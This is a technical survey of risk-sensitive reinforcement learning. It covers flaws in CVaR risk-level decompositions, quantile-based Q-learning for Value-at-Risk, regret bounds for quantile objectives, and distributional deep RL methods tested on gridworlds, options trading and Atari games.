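Ni and Lai proposed the same construction for EVaR in 2022, with an additional limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original state probabilities. Hau and colleagues refuted it with a problem in which the agent makes no choices. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states, with rewards of 1 and 0, and α is 0.75. The proposed formula gives 0.33, but the EVaR is about 0.14.

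The formula requires every new risk level to be at most 1, which keeps the adversary within CVaR's limit, and 0.33 is the true CVaR. EVaR's adversary is limited only by its divergence budget, and in this problem it can use the whole budget on the choice of state because nothing random happens afterwards.

Hau and colleagues derived a correct decomposition, in which the adversary divides this budget between the choice of state and the events that follow. It is exact for a fixed policy but still fails when the agent uses it to choose a policy, for the same reason as the CVaR version. The search over β described earlier for EVaR doesn't use either decomposition and remains valid.

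A risk-level decomposition does work for VaR, because there the search over levels is a maximisation, and two maximisations can swap places.

### The evaluation gap

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand asked why a decomposition that is exact for fixed policies fails during optimisation. The method searches over policies whose actions depend on the risk level, so they aren't fixed in the required sense. Godbout and Durand defined the CVaR evaluation gap as the value the method assigns to such a policy minus the static CVaR of the agent's actual behaviour. They proved that the gap is never negative, so the method can overrate a policy but never underrate it.

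The gap is zero exactly when there is a way to assign a risk level to every point of every possible episode that meets three conditions:

- The level starts at α, and at the end of each episode it equals α times the factor by which the true worst case raises that episode's probability.
- At each step, the average of the possible next levels, weighted by their original probabilities, equals the current level.
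- At each assigned level, the policy chooses the action that the agent actually took.

In the three-action problem at α = 0.5, suppose the policy takes the sure 0 in state 1 at levels up to 0.5 and the large gamble at higher levels. The agent reaches state 1 at level 0.5 and takes the 0. The true worst half of its episodes is made up of all those that pass through state 1, so the first two conditions require a level of 1 there. But at level 1 the policy would take the gamble, which violates the last condition. The method assigns this policy a value of 100, but its true CVaR is 0.

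A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the last condition, which is why the original decomposition is correct. The computed value also equals the true CVaR for some policies that use the level. If the agent takes the medium gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the sure 0 below, both are 50, the highest CVaR any policy can achieve. But an algorithm that maximises the computed value favours policies whose CVaR the method overestimates, so it will choose the policy rated at 100 instead.

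Godbout and Durand also proved that a single policy cannot always be optimal for every α. In the three-action problem, the best action is the sure 0 at α = 0.25, the medium gamble at α = 0.5 and the large gamble at α = 0.75, but the correct risk level in state 1 is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level would therefore have to take three different actions for the same state and level. This holds whichever algorithm produces the policy.

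They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level, which they say methods with a running total must also do. This underrates those methods. The best starting budgets for the three values of α are 0, 200 and 600, so an agent that tracks its budget can tell the cases apart. The Q-table of Muni and colleagues covers all three after one round of training.

No one yet knows how common evaluation gaps are, or whether every good policy has a version without one. Godbout and Durand also leave open how to detect a gap without separately computing the policy's true worst case. They still think the risk level is promising because its range is fixed, provided that future algorithms target one α at a time.

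### What inherited the error and what survives

Hau and colleagues find the flawed step in several later works. Chapman and colleagues used it in 2019 to analyse the safety of control systems, and Jin and colleagues used it the same year to plan the motion of automated vehicles among human drivers. Ding and Feinberg relied on the same assumption in work on computing CVaR-optimal policies. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes extended the method in 2021, without a proof, to agents that are uncertain about their environment. These systems may still have behaved well, since the method is correct wherever a saddle point exists, but they are no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

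The error lasted eight years, and Hau and colleagues suspect that researchers missed it because the decomposition works for evaluating a policy. Chapman and colleagues had hinted at a problem in 2019 and 2022. Hau and colleagues also thank Chow for comments that inspired their paper.

The decomposition still evaluates fixed policies correctly, and Stanko and Macek's faster calculation still solves the same equation. Chow and colleagues' other main result is that static CVaR equals the expected outcome under the worst modelling errors within a given budget. This result still holds because it describes a policy's score and involves no swap.

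The usual tests of a learner offer little protection against this kind of mistake. A convergence proof only shows that the learner reaches the solution of its Bellman equation, even if that equation is wrong. Comparing the learned values with those from value iteration doesn't help either, because both methods would give 4 in the two-state problem. Evaluating every policy in a very small problem would have exposed the error, since the counterexample has only two deterministic policies.

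In larger problems, a designer can run the policy many times and compare the CVaR of its returns with the computed value. The best achievable CVaR is at least the policy's own CVaR and at most the computed value, so if the two agree, the policy is optimal up to sampling error. In the three-action problem at α = 0.5, the computed value is 100 and the policy's CVaR is 0. The designer would know from this gap that something was wrong, but not that the best policy scores 50.

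## Quantiles: a Q-learning method that optimises Value-at-Risk

Many practical targets take the form of Value-at-Risk (VaR), a return that the agent reaches or beats with a chosen probability. For example, *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) cites Amazon's report that it optimises the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services. Adding a risk level to the state gives an exact method for choosing a policy for VaR, but not for CVaR. In 2024, Hau and colleagues turned that method into a form of Q-learning.

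### Dividing an allowance for failure

VaR is at least z exactly when the probability of a return below z is at most α. If the agent moves to state s with probability p_s, its overall probability of missing z is the average of its probabilities of missing z from each state. The agent can therefore treat α as an allowance for failure and divide it among the states. If state s gets the level ζ_s, then

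VaR_α[X] = max over ζ of (min over s of VaR_{ζ_s}[X | s]), where Σ p_s ζ_s ≤ α.

The minimum appears because the agent has to meet the same target from every state. The agent wants the division that supports the highest target, so the formula maximises over divisions. Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that this maximum can therefore be swapped with the maximum over policies. The same swap fails for CVaR because an adversary chooses the levels to minimise the score. The choice of action can also move inside the minimum over states, because the agent chooses separately in each state.

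The two-state counterexample from the previous section shows the difference. The agent starts in either state with equal probability. State 2 pays 10, and state 1 offers a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 otherwise. At α = 0.25, the two levels may add up to 0.5:

| Level in state 1 | Level in state 2 | Best VaR in state 1 | VaR in state 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
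| 0 | 0.5 | 0 (sure 0) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 (sure 0) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 (gamble) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 (gamble) | 10 | 10 |

The method gives 10 and chooses the gamble. This is correct because the agent gets at least 10 in 80% of episodes with the gamble, but in only 50% with the sure 0.

### Planning with known probabilities

Repeating the division at every step gives a Bellman equation for the best VaR from state s at level α:

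v_t(s,α) = max over a and ζ of { r(s,a) + min over s′ of v_{t+1}(s′, ζ_{s′}) }, where Σ P(s′|s,a) ζ_{s′} ≤ α.

Li, Zhong and Brandeau derived a recursion of this kind in *Quantile Markov Decision Process*. They maximised the lower end of the range of possible quantiles, while VaR as defined here is the upper end. Hau and colleagues found that the lower end requires a strict inequality in the constraint, but Li and colleagues used a weak one.

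The difference can be large. The gamble from the first section pays 20 with probability 0.9 and loses 30 otherwise. Suppose that winning and losing lead to different states. At α = 0.1, the weak inequality lets a planner give the losing state a level of 1, which removes it from the minimum. The formula then returns 20, but the lower quantile is −30. With the strict inequality, the planner cannot exclude the losing state, so the formula returns −30.

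Either version needs the transition probabilities, because ignoring a likely next state uses more of the allowance than ignoring an unlikely one. A learner that sees a single next state cannot tell whether that state is common or rare.

*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* uses another exact method, which fixes a target return z instead of the level α. For a given z, minimising the probability of a return below z is an ordinary expected-utility problem. The minimum probability can only rise with z, so a binary search finds the highest target the agent can meet at level α. This avoids the multiple peaks that complicate the search over thresholds for CVaR. But a learner using this method would get feedback only at the end of the episode, when it finds out whether it reached the target.

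### Drawing the next level at random

Hau and colleagues removed the transition probabilities by rewriting the division as a random draw. A standard way to simulate a random number is to pick a level U uniformly between 0 and 1 and read off the quantile at that level. If the agent lands in S′ and draws U, then VaR_U[X | S′] therefore has the same distribution as X itself, and

VaR_α[X] = VaR_α[ VaR_U[X | S′] ].

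With a choice of actions, the Bellman equation becomes

q_t(s,α,a) = VaR_α[ r(s,a) + max over a′ of q_{t+1}(S′, U, a′) ].

The outer VaR is taken over two random quantities, the next state and the level. The constraint is no longer needed because states that occur more often contribute more of the draws.

The maximum inside lets the agent pick a different action for every U, so it can combine outcomes that no single policy produces together. In the two-state example, taking the better action for each U in state 1 gives 0 for U below 0.4 and 100 above it. Combined with state 2, this gives 0, 10 and 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a distribution that no policy can produce. The CVaR method failed because it averaged over the tail of such a composite. Computing VaR only requires the probability that the composite falls below one target z. In each state, this equals the lowest probability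 of missing z that any action can achieve, and a single action achieves it. Every quantile of the composite is therefore attainable, although different quantiles may require different policies.

For the same reason, a designer cannot recover the best CVaR by averaging the computed VaR values over all levels up to α. In the two-state example at α = 0.5, that average is 6, but the best achievable CVaR is 0.

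### The quantile loss and its flat stretches

An observed transition and a random level now give one sample of the quantity whose quantile the agent needs. The agent can estimate that quantile from samples by minimising the quantile loss. For a guess y and a sample x, the loss is α(x − y) if the sample is higher and (1 − α)(y − x) if it is lower. With step size η, a gradient step therefore raises the guess by αη after a higher sample and lowers it by (1 − α)η after a lower one. At α = 0.25, downward steps are three times as large as upward steps, so the guess settles where a quarter of the samples fall below it.

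The size of the surprise does not affect the size of the step, so learning is much steadier than with the entropic update, where a single terrible outcome can move an entry exponentially far. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) proves that a related method converges under weaker assumptions than classical proofs usually need, and attributes this to the bounded updates. Deep methods such as implicit quantile networks use a similar loss to learn whole distributions of returns.

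The trouble comes when the quantile is not unique. For the gamble that pays 20 or loses 30, the average step between −30 and 20 depends on α:

- At α = 0.2, it is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.1 times η, so the guess rises to 20.
- At α = 0.05, it is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95 = −0.05 times η, so the guess falls to −30.
- At α = 0.1, it is exactly zero, and the guess can come to rest anywhere in between.

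Problems with finitely many states and fixed rewards have many such ties, because their returns take only finitely many values. In a sequence of decisions, an undetermined entry can also leave the entries for earlier states undetermined, because it becomes part of their targets. The learning equation then has many solutions, so a convergence proof cannot rely on a unique one.

### Softening the loss

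Hau and colleagues replace the quantile loss with a softened one that has a unique minimum. A parameter κ sets how far it departs from the original. For the surprise

z = r + max over a′ of q_{t+1}(s′, u, a′) − q_t(s,α,a),

an update with the required properties is

q_t(s,α,a) ← q_t(s,α,a) + η · w · sign(z) · [ min(|z|/κ, 1) + κ · max(|z| − κ, 0) ],

where w is α if z is positive and 1 − α if it is negative. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary quantile step, except that it shrinks smoothly to zero when the surprise is smaller than κ. The other term makes the step grow slowly with larger surprises, which gives the flat stretches a slope.

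The agent can apply this update to every level α after each transition. Because u is known to be uniform, the agent can also average the step over all the levels in its table instead of drawing one random u, so only the next state has to come from experience.

Softening makes the answer unique, but the answer can still be wrong. For the gamble at α = 0.1, the update above settles at −5, halfway between −30 and 20, whereas the VaR is 20. The entry can also be wrong at levels near a tie. At α = 0.2, where the VaR is also 20, it settles at 19.99 with κ = 0.01 but at 8.4 with κ = 0.1. At α = 0.11, κ = 0.01 gives about 1.7, and the entry gets close to 20 only when κ is nearer 0.001. The part of the step that grows with the error comes from an asymmetric squared loss, so a large κ pulls the result from a quantile towards an expectile. A designer therefore has to choose κ to suit the range of returns,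 but a very small κ brings back the nearly flat loss that softening was meant to remove.

### Tracking the risk level while acting

The agent uses random levels only for learning. When it acts, it uses its table to work out which level applies after each step. Suppose it takes action a at level α, and the table entry is z. It then aims for a return of at least z. After it receives a reward r and lands in s′, it still needs at least z − r. Its new level is the lowest u for which the best entry in s′ is at least z − r.

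In the two-stage problem from the section on running totals, the agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays −5 or 15 with equal probability. At the second stage, the best VaR is 0 for levels below 0.5 and 15 for levels from 0.5 up. Adding the first reward gives 0, 10, 15 and 25 with equal probability, so the best VaR at α = 0.3 is 10.

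When the agent acts on this, its target is 10. If the first reward is 0, it still needs 10. The lowest level at which it can get 10 is 0.5, so it moves to that level and gambles. If the first reward is 10, it needs nothing more, so it moves to level 0 and takes the certain reward of 0. It misses the target only if it receives 0 and then loses the gamble, which happens with probability 0.25. A policy that ignores the first reward can guarantee no more than 5 at the starting level.

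The remaining target z − r is a running total, much like the budget in the exact CVaR method, so the agent keeps track of its past rewards as it acts. Its table still needs only a grid of levels between 0 and 1.

### What the grid and the theorem guarantee

A computer can store only finitely many levels, so a planner has to round each drawn level to a grid. Best values never fall as the level rises, so rounding down gives a lower bound on the best VaR and rounding up gives an upper bound. With J evenly spaced levels, rounding down adds at most 1/J to the computed probability of missing a target at each step. Over 100 steps with 4,096 levels, this adds up to at most 2.4 percentage points. A planner that aims for the best 25% quantile would then find a policy whose 25% quantile is at least as good as the best achievable 22.6% quantile. Depending on the problem, the best 22.6% and 25% quantiles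 may be almost equal, or a rare disaster may make them differ widely.

The convergence theorem shows that, on a finite horizon and under the usual conditions on visits and step sizes, the learning version's table converges to the unique solution of the softened Bellman equation. That solution depends on κ and the grid, and may differ from the exact VaR. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so a designer cannot use it to decide how many episodes to run.

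Hau and colleagues suggest that the analysis in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* might be adapted to the original loss. That proof can handle a loss with a corner because it uses differential inclusions, which generalise differential equations by allowing more than one direction of motion at a point. But it deals with estimating the returns of a fixed policy, so an extension would also have to handle the maximum over actions.

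### Tests on seven problems

Hau and colleagues compared the planning version with other methods on seven tabular problems. They used 4,096 risk levels, ran each policy for 10,000 episodes and measured the 25% quantile of the returns. The planning version uses known transition probabilities, so these results test the decomposition but not how well an agent learns from samples.

On cliff walking, the method scored −9.11, while a policy that maximised nested VaR scored −86.10. Nested VaR can be too low or too high, so an agent that uses it may be far too cautious in some problems and nearly ignore risk in others. Ten coin flips that each pay 0 or 10 have a 25% quantile of 40, but their nested VaR is 0. Ten plays of the gamble that pays 20 or loses 30 have a 25% quantile of 100, but their nested VaR is 200, because a 10% chance of loss doesn't affect the 25% quantile of a single play.

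On machine replacement, the method scored −2.84, only 0.11 better than a risk-neutral policy (−2.95). A distributional baseline, which tracks the distribution of returns but lacks the exact decomposition, scored −18.21, more than 15 worse than the risk-neutral policy. This unsound way of accounting for risk therefore did worse than ignoring risk, as a fixed β did in the entropic tests on the same kind of problem.

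With 10,000 episodes, the sampling error is modest. The measured 25% quantile should lie between the true 24% and 26% quantiles about 98% of the time. The choice of level matters more. A 25% quantile describes a bad but common outcome, and good results there are weak evidence about the 1% quantile, where rounding errors in the level and in the estimated probabilities are much larger relative to α.

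In a separate experiment, Hau and colleagues found that the Q-learning version's results converged to those of the planning version in tabular problems. Both versions use the same Bellman equation, which has a valid proof, unlike the one in the CVaR method. The simulated episodes also check the planner's policies independently. The Q-learning version has not been tested on problems too large for planning, where an agent would need to learn.

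### The tail below the quantile

The main objection to the method is that VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, which makes it the wrong objective for many safety problems. Suppose a lost gamble in the two-stage problem gives a reward of −5,000 instead of −5. At α = 0.3, the agent makes the same choices and its VaR is still 10, but its mean return falls to about −1,240 and its CVaR to about −4,165.

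The agent behaves worst once it can no longer reach its target, because every action then misses and it has no reason to prefer a small loss to a catastrophe. For example, a delivery robot that maximised its probability of arriving on time would have no incentive to drive carefully once it was certain to be late. Breaking ties in favour of the higher mean would help then, but not earlier, when a reckless action may still offer the best chance of success.

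The objection matters less when a miss costs about the same whatever its size, as in a contract with a fixed penalty for late delivery, or when the designer knows that the worst outcomes are limited. Otherwise, the method's exactness is a poor reason to choose VaR over CVaR, since there is also an exact CVaR method that uses a running total.

The restriction to tables and finite horizons is easier to address in principle. Hau and colleagues wrote in 2023 that standard techniques extend the decomposition to infinite-horizon discounted problems. A neural network could replace the table and take the level as an input, much as deep distributional methods do. But the convergence theorem covers neither extension, and small errors in a network's estimates can change the level the agent infers when it acts. Such errors could build up over a long episode.

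### Exploring with a quantile objective

Convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the agent visits every state and action infinitely often, but they don't specify how it should explore. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) addresses exploration with a model-based method called UCB-QRL. Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities and forms a set of models consistent with its data. It then picks the policy and the model in that set that together give the highest quantile, and follows the policy for one episode. If the optimistic model is wrong, the new data help rule it out.

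Regret here is the total shortfall in the quantile over all episodes. For S states, A actions, H steps and T episodes, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues proved that, with high probability, regret is at most of the order of

(2/m)^H · H · √(SATH),

ignoring logarithmic factors. They first posted the bound with an exponent of H + 1, and the version that Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues published in May 2026 has H. The margin m measures how firmly the data can pin down a quantile. It is a lower limit on the jumps in the distribution of future returns, that is, on the probability of any single value that those returns can take. A tiny error in the estimated probabilities can move a quantile across a gap between two outcomes, and a large jump makes this less likely.

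Regret per episode shrinks like 1/√T, as in risk-neutral learning, but the factor in front can be very large. If the future rewards come from ten coin flips, the rarest total has a probability of 1/1,024, so m can be no larger than that. Over ten steps, the factor (2/m)^H is then at least about 10³³, and the bound would be useless for any number of episodes that an agent could run. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues describe the factor as worst-case compounding and leave open whether a better analysis could reduce it.

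They also conjecture that without this minimum margin on the candidate models, the agent's regret could keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes. The planning step therefore considers only models with a margin of at least m, although a designer would not normally know m. They suggest starting with a guess and lowering it if regret seems to grow linearly. But an agent cannot observe its regret directly, because it doesn't know the best achievable quantile.

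Two further problems keep the theorem from yielding a usable algorithm. First, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues have no efficient way to search jointly over policies and models, and propose combining the recursion of Li and colleagues with an existing optimistic planner. Second, their definition of regret compares the agent with policies that depend only on the state and the time step. In the two-stage problem at α = 0.3, the best such policy guarantees 5, so an agent could have no regret and still miss the 10 that a policy with memory can guarantee. They list proving any regret bound for model-free methods, such as Q-learning for VaR, as an open problem.

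## Learning the whole return distribution with deep networks

Most of the methods so far store their values in a table, whereas distributional reinforcement learning already works with deep networks. The agent learns the probability distribution of the return instead of its mean, so it can compute any risk measure from that distribution and use it to choose actions. However, choosing each action by the CVaR of the return that follows does not, in general, maximise the CVaR of the whole episode.

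### The distributional Bellman equation

For a fixed policy, let Z(s,a) be the random return after action a in state s. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s,a) = R + γ · Z(S′,A′), in distribution,

where R is the random reward, S′ the next state and A′ the policy's action there. "In distribution" means that both sides take the same values with the same probabilities. For example, if a coin flip pays 0 or 10 and leads to a second such flip, the undiscounted return is 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The ordinary Bellman equation would keep only the mean, 10.

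Bellemare and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a fixed policy, each update multiplies the 1-Wasserstein distance between any two guesses of the return distribution by at most γ. This distance is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. If the agent also improves its policy by maximising the mean, the means still converge, but the distributions may not, because the agent may keep switching between policies that have the same mean return but very different distributions.

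A network can represent each action's return distribution by N quantiles, at levels 0.5/N, 1.5/N and so on. After a transition with reward r, each quantile θ of the next state's distribution gives a target r + γθ, and the agent adjusts its estimates with the quantile loss from the previous section. CVaR has no such loss, but the agent can approximate it by averaging the lowest quantiles. With ten quantiles, the gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.9 and loses 30 otherwise has one quantile at −30 and nine at 20. The two lowest average −5, which is the correct CVaR at α = 0.2.

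The approximation is weakest for rare, large losses. With 100 quantiles, the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.01 depends only on the quantile at level 0.005. If an action has a return of −1,000 with probability 0.004 and 0 otherwise, that quantile is 0, so the estimate is also 0, but the true CVaR is −400.

Implicit quantile networks, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, take the quantile level as an input, so they can output a quantile at any level. To act cautiously, the agent averages each action's quantiles at random levels between 0 and α, instead of between 0 and 1, and picks the action with the highest average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that other risk measures require only a different choice and weighting of quantiles. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, choose actions by a weighted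 sum of the mean and a tail measure. They aim to maximise the mean while limiting the probability of a very low return, but acknowledge that their rule is not exactly equivalent to this goal.

### What the greedy rule gets wrong

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) uses two counterexamples at α = 0.4 to prove that choosing actions by their estimated CVaR can fail to optimise both static and nested CVaR.

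In the example for static CVaR, a coin flip either gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or gives 0 and leads to a choice. The agent can take a sure 1 or flip again for 0 or 10. The second flip has a CVaR of 0, so an agent following the greedy rule takes the 1. The worst 40% of episodes then all return 1, so the CVaR is 1. If the agent flips again, only a quarter of episodes return 0 and the rest return 10, so the CVaR is 0.15 × 10/0.4 = 3.75. The agent makes only one decision, so the problem is not a lack of memory.

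In the example for nested CVaR, the agent first chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a risky route. The route leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 10 or to one where a coin flip decides between 0 and 10. Overall, the route gives 0 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, so under the greedy rule it has a CVaR of 3.75 and the agent takes it. Nested CVaR scores the coin-flip state at 0, and therefore the whole route at 0, so its best policy is to take the certain reward.

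The greedy rule applies static CVaR in every state as if the episode started there. With this rule, the agent may choose the wrong policy, but each return distribution it stores can belong to a real one. The method that added a risk level to the state, by contrast, combines outcomes from different actions into a distribution that no policy can produce.

### Lim and Malik's repair

The repair reuses the running budget from the exact CVaR method. The agent picks its first action by CVaR and sets its budget to the α-quantile of that action's return. After each reward, it updates the budget and takes the action with the lowest expected shortfall, which it calculates from the learned quantiles. In the example for static CVaR, the budget is 10. After a first payment of 0, taking the sure 1 would leave a shortfall of 9, while taking the second flip would leave an average shortfall of 5, so the agent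 flips. Training uses the same rule to choose the next action in each target.

The network still stores only one distribution for each state and action, but the same action in the same state can lead to different distributions of future returns. This is because an agent with a large budget may take risks later, while one with a small budget plays safe. Lim and Malik therefore assume that some stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, is optimal for static CVaR. Under this assumption and some further conditions, they prove that the optimal policy's return distributions are a fixed point of their update. They don't prove that learning reaches this fixed point, though it did in simple problems with known answers, including some whose best policy was not stationary.

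*Beyond CVaR* (2025) describes the assumption as a special setting in which the state needs no extra variable. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also criticises the lack of a convergence result, the restriction to CVaR, and the use of learned estimates to set the budget.

The agent can settle on the wrong budget even if those estimates are exact. In the earlier two-stage problem, the agent receives 0 or 10 and then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble for −5 or 15. If it starts with a budget of 0 at α = 0.5, it takes the sure 0 after a first reward of 0. Half of its returns are then 0 and the rest are higher, so the lower median, which Lim and Malik's definition uses, is also 0. The budget therefore stays at 0 and gives a CVaR of 0, while a budget of 10 would give a CVaR of 2.5.

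Lim and Malik compared their method with the greedy rule in three settings. In a problem with three successive choices between a risky and a safe reward, the best fixed policy takes the risky action all three times for α above about 0.63. The greedy rule takes the safe action at the last choice for any α below about 0.83, because it ignores the rewards already collected. Lim and Malik's method had a higher CVaR than the greedy rule at every α tested.

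In the second test, agents decided when to exercise stock options. Lim and Malik trained them on simulated prices fitted to data for ten large US companies from 2005 to 2015, then tested them on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The repaired method again did better, especially at low α. In the Atari game Asterix, after 30 million training steps, the repaired method had the best CVaR overall at α = 0.25, and the greedy rule did worse than a risk-neutral agent in both mean and CVaR. The Asterix results come from only three random seeds, so they are weak evidence about how the methods rank in general.

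### Distributions that depend on the running total

The remaining step is to let the stored distribution depend on the running total as well. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, did this at Google DeepMind. They track the negative of the budget, which they call the stock, so a starting stock of −10 means that the agent needs 10. If c_t is the stock at step t and G_t is the return from then on, then

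c_t + G_t = (c₀ + G₀)/γᵗ.

The stock plus the future return is therefore always a rescaled version of the final result, so an agent that controls the distribution of one also controls the distribution of the other.

Distributional value iteration repeats three operations for every state and stock:

- Combine the rewards and the stored distributions of the next states into a return distribution for each action.
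- Add the current stock to each distribution and score the result with the chosen objective.
- Store the return distribution of the action with the highest score.

The planner stores the distribution because the score alone isn't enough to calculate the scores of earlier states. If every episode ends within n steps, n sweeps produce an optimal policy for any objective that meets the first two conditions below. In discounted problems without a fixed end, the policy's distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to γⁿ if the objective also meets the third.

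### Which objectives qualify

The conditions concern how an objective ranks distributions:

- **Indifference to mixtures:** If one option scores at least as well as another from every possible starting point, it must still do so when the starting point is random.
- **Indifference to γ:** Multiplying all outcomes of two distributions by γ must not reverse their ranking.
- **Lipschitz continuity:** A small change in the distribution, measured by 1-Wasserstein distance, must change the score by at most a fixed multiple of that distance.

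Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that if either of the first two conditions fails, an agent can choose badly even if it already knows the optimal return distributions. For endless problems, they don't know whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary, but the first two conditions alone are not sufficient.

Lim and Malik's example for static CVaR shows that CVaR fails the first condition. After a first payment of 0, the certain payment of 1 has a higher CVaR than the second flip, and after a first payment of 10 there is no choice to make. But over both cases combined, the second flip has the higher CVaR. In the table, x is the starting stock plus the discounted return.

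| Objective | Episodes of limited length | Endless discounted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean of x | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Smallest average distance of x from 0 | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Smallest average shortfall of x below 0 | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Smallest average squared distance of x from 0 | Guaranteed | No guarantee |
| Highest probability that x is above 0 | Guaranteed | Can fail |
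| Highest exponential utility of x | Guaranteed only without discounting | Can fail |
| Highest CVaR of x, applied directly | Can fail | Can fail |

Maximizing the probability that x is above 0 fails in problems with no time limit because the agent may put off collecting a reward forever. Suppose it starts with a stock of 0 and can either collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Discounting shrinks the reward but never to zero, so waiting one more step doesn't change the probability of a positive total. The two choices therefore tie at every step, and the planner may always choose to wait.

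Exponential utility fails the second condition because the agent becomes more willing to gamble as the stakes shrink. This is why the discounted entropic methods needed a shrinking β.

Every objective in the table except the last is an expected utility, meaning the average of some function of x. The method can also handle some objectives that are not expected utilities, such as a score of 1 if x is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, for episodes of limited length. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that no redesign of the rewards can turn such an objective into an ordinary problem of maximising a mean, even when the state includes the stock.

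A redesign is possible for most objectives in the table. For the average shortfall, their general formula gives exactly the redistributed reward that Muni and colleagues use in their tabular CVaR method. CVaR therefore does not require planning with whole distributions, but doing so has the advantage that the same learned distribution can serve several objectives.

### CVaR as a choice of starting stock

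The planner can optimise the average shortfall directly, although it cannot optimise CVaR directly. It minimises the average shortfall for every starting stock, then uses the earlier threshold formula, with the threshold equal to minus the starting stock, to pick the stock that gives the highest CVaR.

This method can start from any distributions whose outcomes have a bounded average size, whereas Bäuerle and Ott's value iteration needs a starting guess of a particular shape. The distributions describe only future rewards, so the average size of their outcomes stays bounded even as the stock grows.

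Ávila Pires and colleagues state that the planner's CVaR is within 4ε of the best if its shortfall is within ε of the best and it tries starting stocks spaced ε apart. This bound is too low when α is small, because the CVaR formula divides errors in the shortfall by α. For example, needlessly adding a 1% chance of losing 100ε raises the average shortfall by at most ε, but can lower CVaR by 100ε at α = 0.01.

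### DηN, the network agent

The theorems assume a planner that knows the transition probabilities and stores exact distributions. To learn from experience, Ávila Pires and colleagues adapted an existing deep agent that learns quantiles and called the result Deep η-Networks, or DηN (pronounced "din"). The network receives the stock and the image of the current state, and outputs 100 or 128 quantiles of the return for each action. The agent picks the action with the highest average utility of stock plus future return, both when it acts and when it builds its training targets.

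None of the optimality guarantees applies to DηN, because it learns from samples, approximates each distribution with a limited number of quantiles, and generalises across states and stocks with a network whose errors the theorems don't cover. DηN is also limited to expected utilities, so it handles CVaR only through the choice of starting stock.

### Gridworld experiments

The first tests used 4-by-4 grids, with about 2 million training steps per run and a discount factor of 0.997 in all but one test. Each training episode began with a random stock so the agent would learn to act under many targets.

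In one deterministic grid, the agent had to produce a specified return by combining rewards of 2 and −1. Across 30 training runs, its average error was at most 0.15 for eight targets between −8 and 7. In another grid, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, it learned to delay collecting a reward until discounting had reduced it to the specified return.

The CVaR test offered a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3. The cells around the risky exit gave a penalty of 2 with probability one half. Ávila Pires and colleagues ran each trained agent at several values of α, choosing the starting stock from 256 values between −10 and 10. At small α the agent went to the safe exit, and as α rose it took the risky one more often. This is the right pattern, but the paper reports the distribution of returns without comparing the agent's CVaR with the best possible.

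Some runs returned 0, which is a poor result at any α. Estimation errors sometimes led the agent to start with a stock at which no action seemed to cause a shortfall. It then chose at random among the tied actions while discounting made the stock more and more negative, until no future reward could make up the difference.

They also tested a risk-seeking version that maximises the average over the best fraction α of outcomes. With α close to 1, this version should behave almost like a risk-neutral agent, but its mean return was 2.6, while the best possible was about 2.99. They attribute the gap to errors in choosing the starting stock.

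In another test, the agent had to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above a limit, with a penalty of 50 per unit of shortfall. When the limit was −6, a direct three-step route was allowed, but the agent took 4.9 steps on average. Raising the penalty to 500 should hardly have changed the best behaviour, yet the average rose to 6.5 steps. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that the agent was too cautious because the penalty magnifies small errors in the estimated shortfall.

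### Pong tests control of the score

The largest experiment used the Atari game Pong, in which each player tries to hit a ball past the other. The agent's reward is 1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. DηN had to minimize the average distance between its discounted score and a specified target, which sometimes meant losing points on purpose.

Ávila Pires and colleagues trained the agent in 12 runs of 75 million steps each, then gave every trained agent the same set of targets.

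| Target score | Average score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every target except 4, probably because the training data contained too few games with such a high score. Ávila Pires and colleagues could not reproduce these results without stock editing, which reuses each recorded sequence as if the agent had started with a different stock. This works because the stock doesn't affect the game. Muni and colleagues use the same fact when they update every budget after one transition.

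Episodes lasted 25 seconds instead of the usual 30 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds adds only about 0.32 to the objective, and one scored after a minute adds about 0.07, so later play would hardly affect it.

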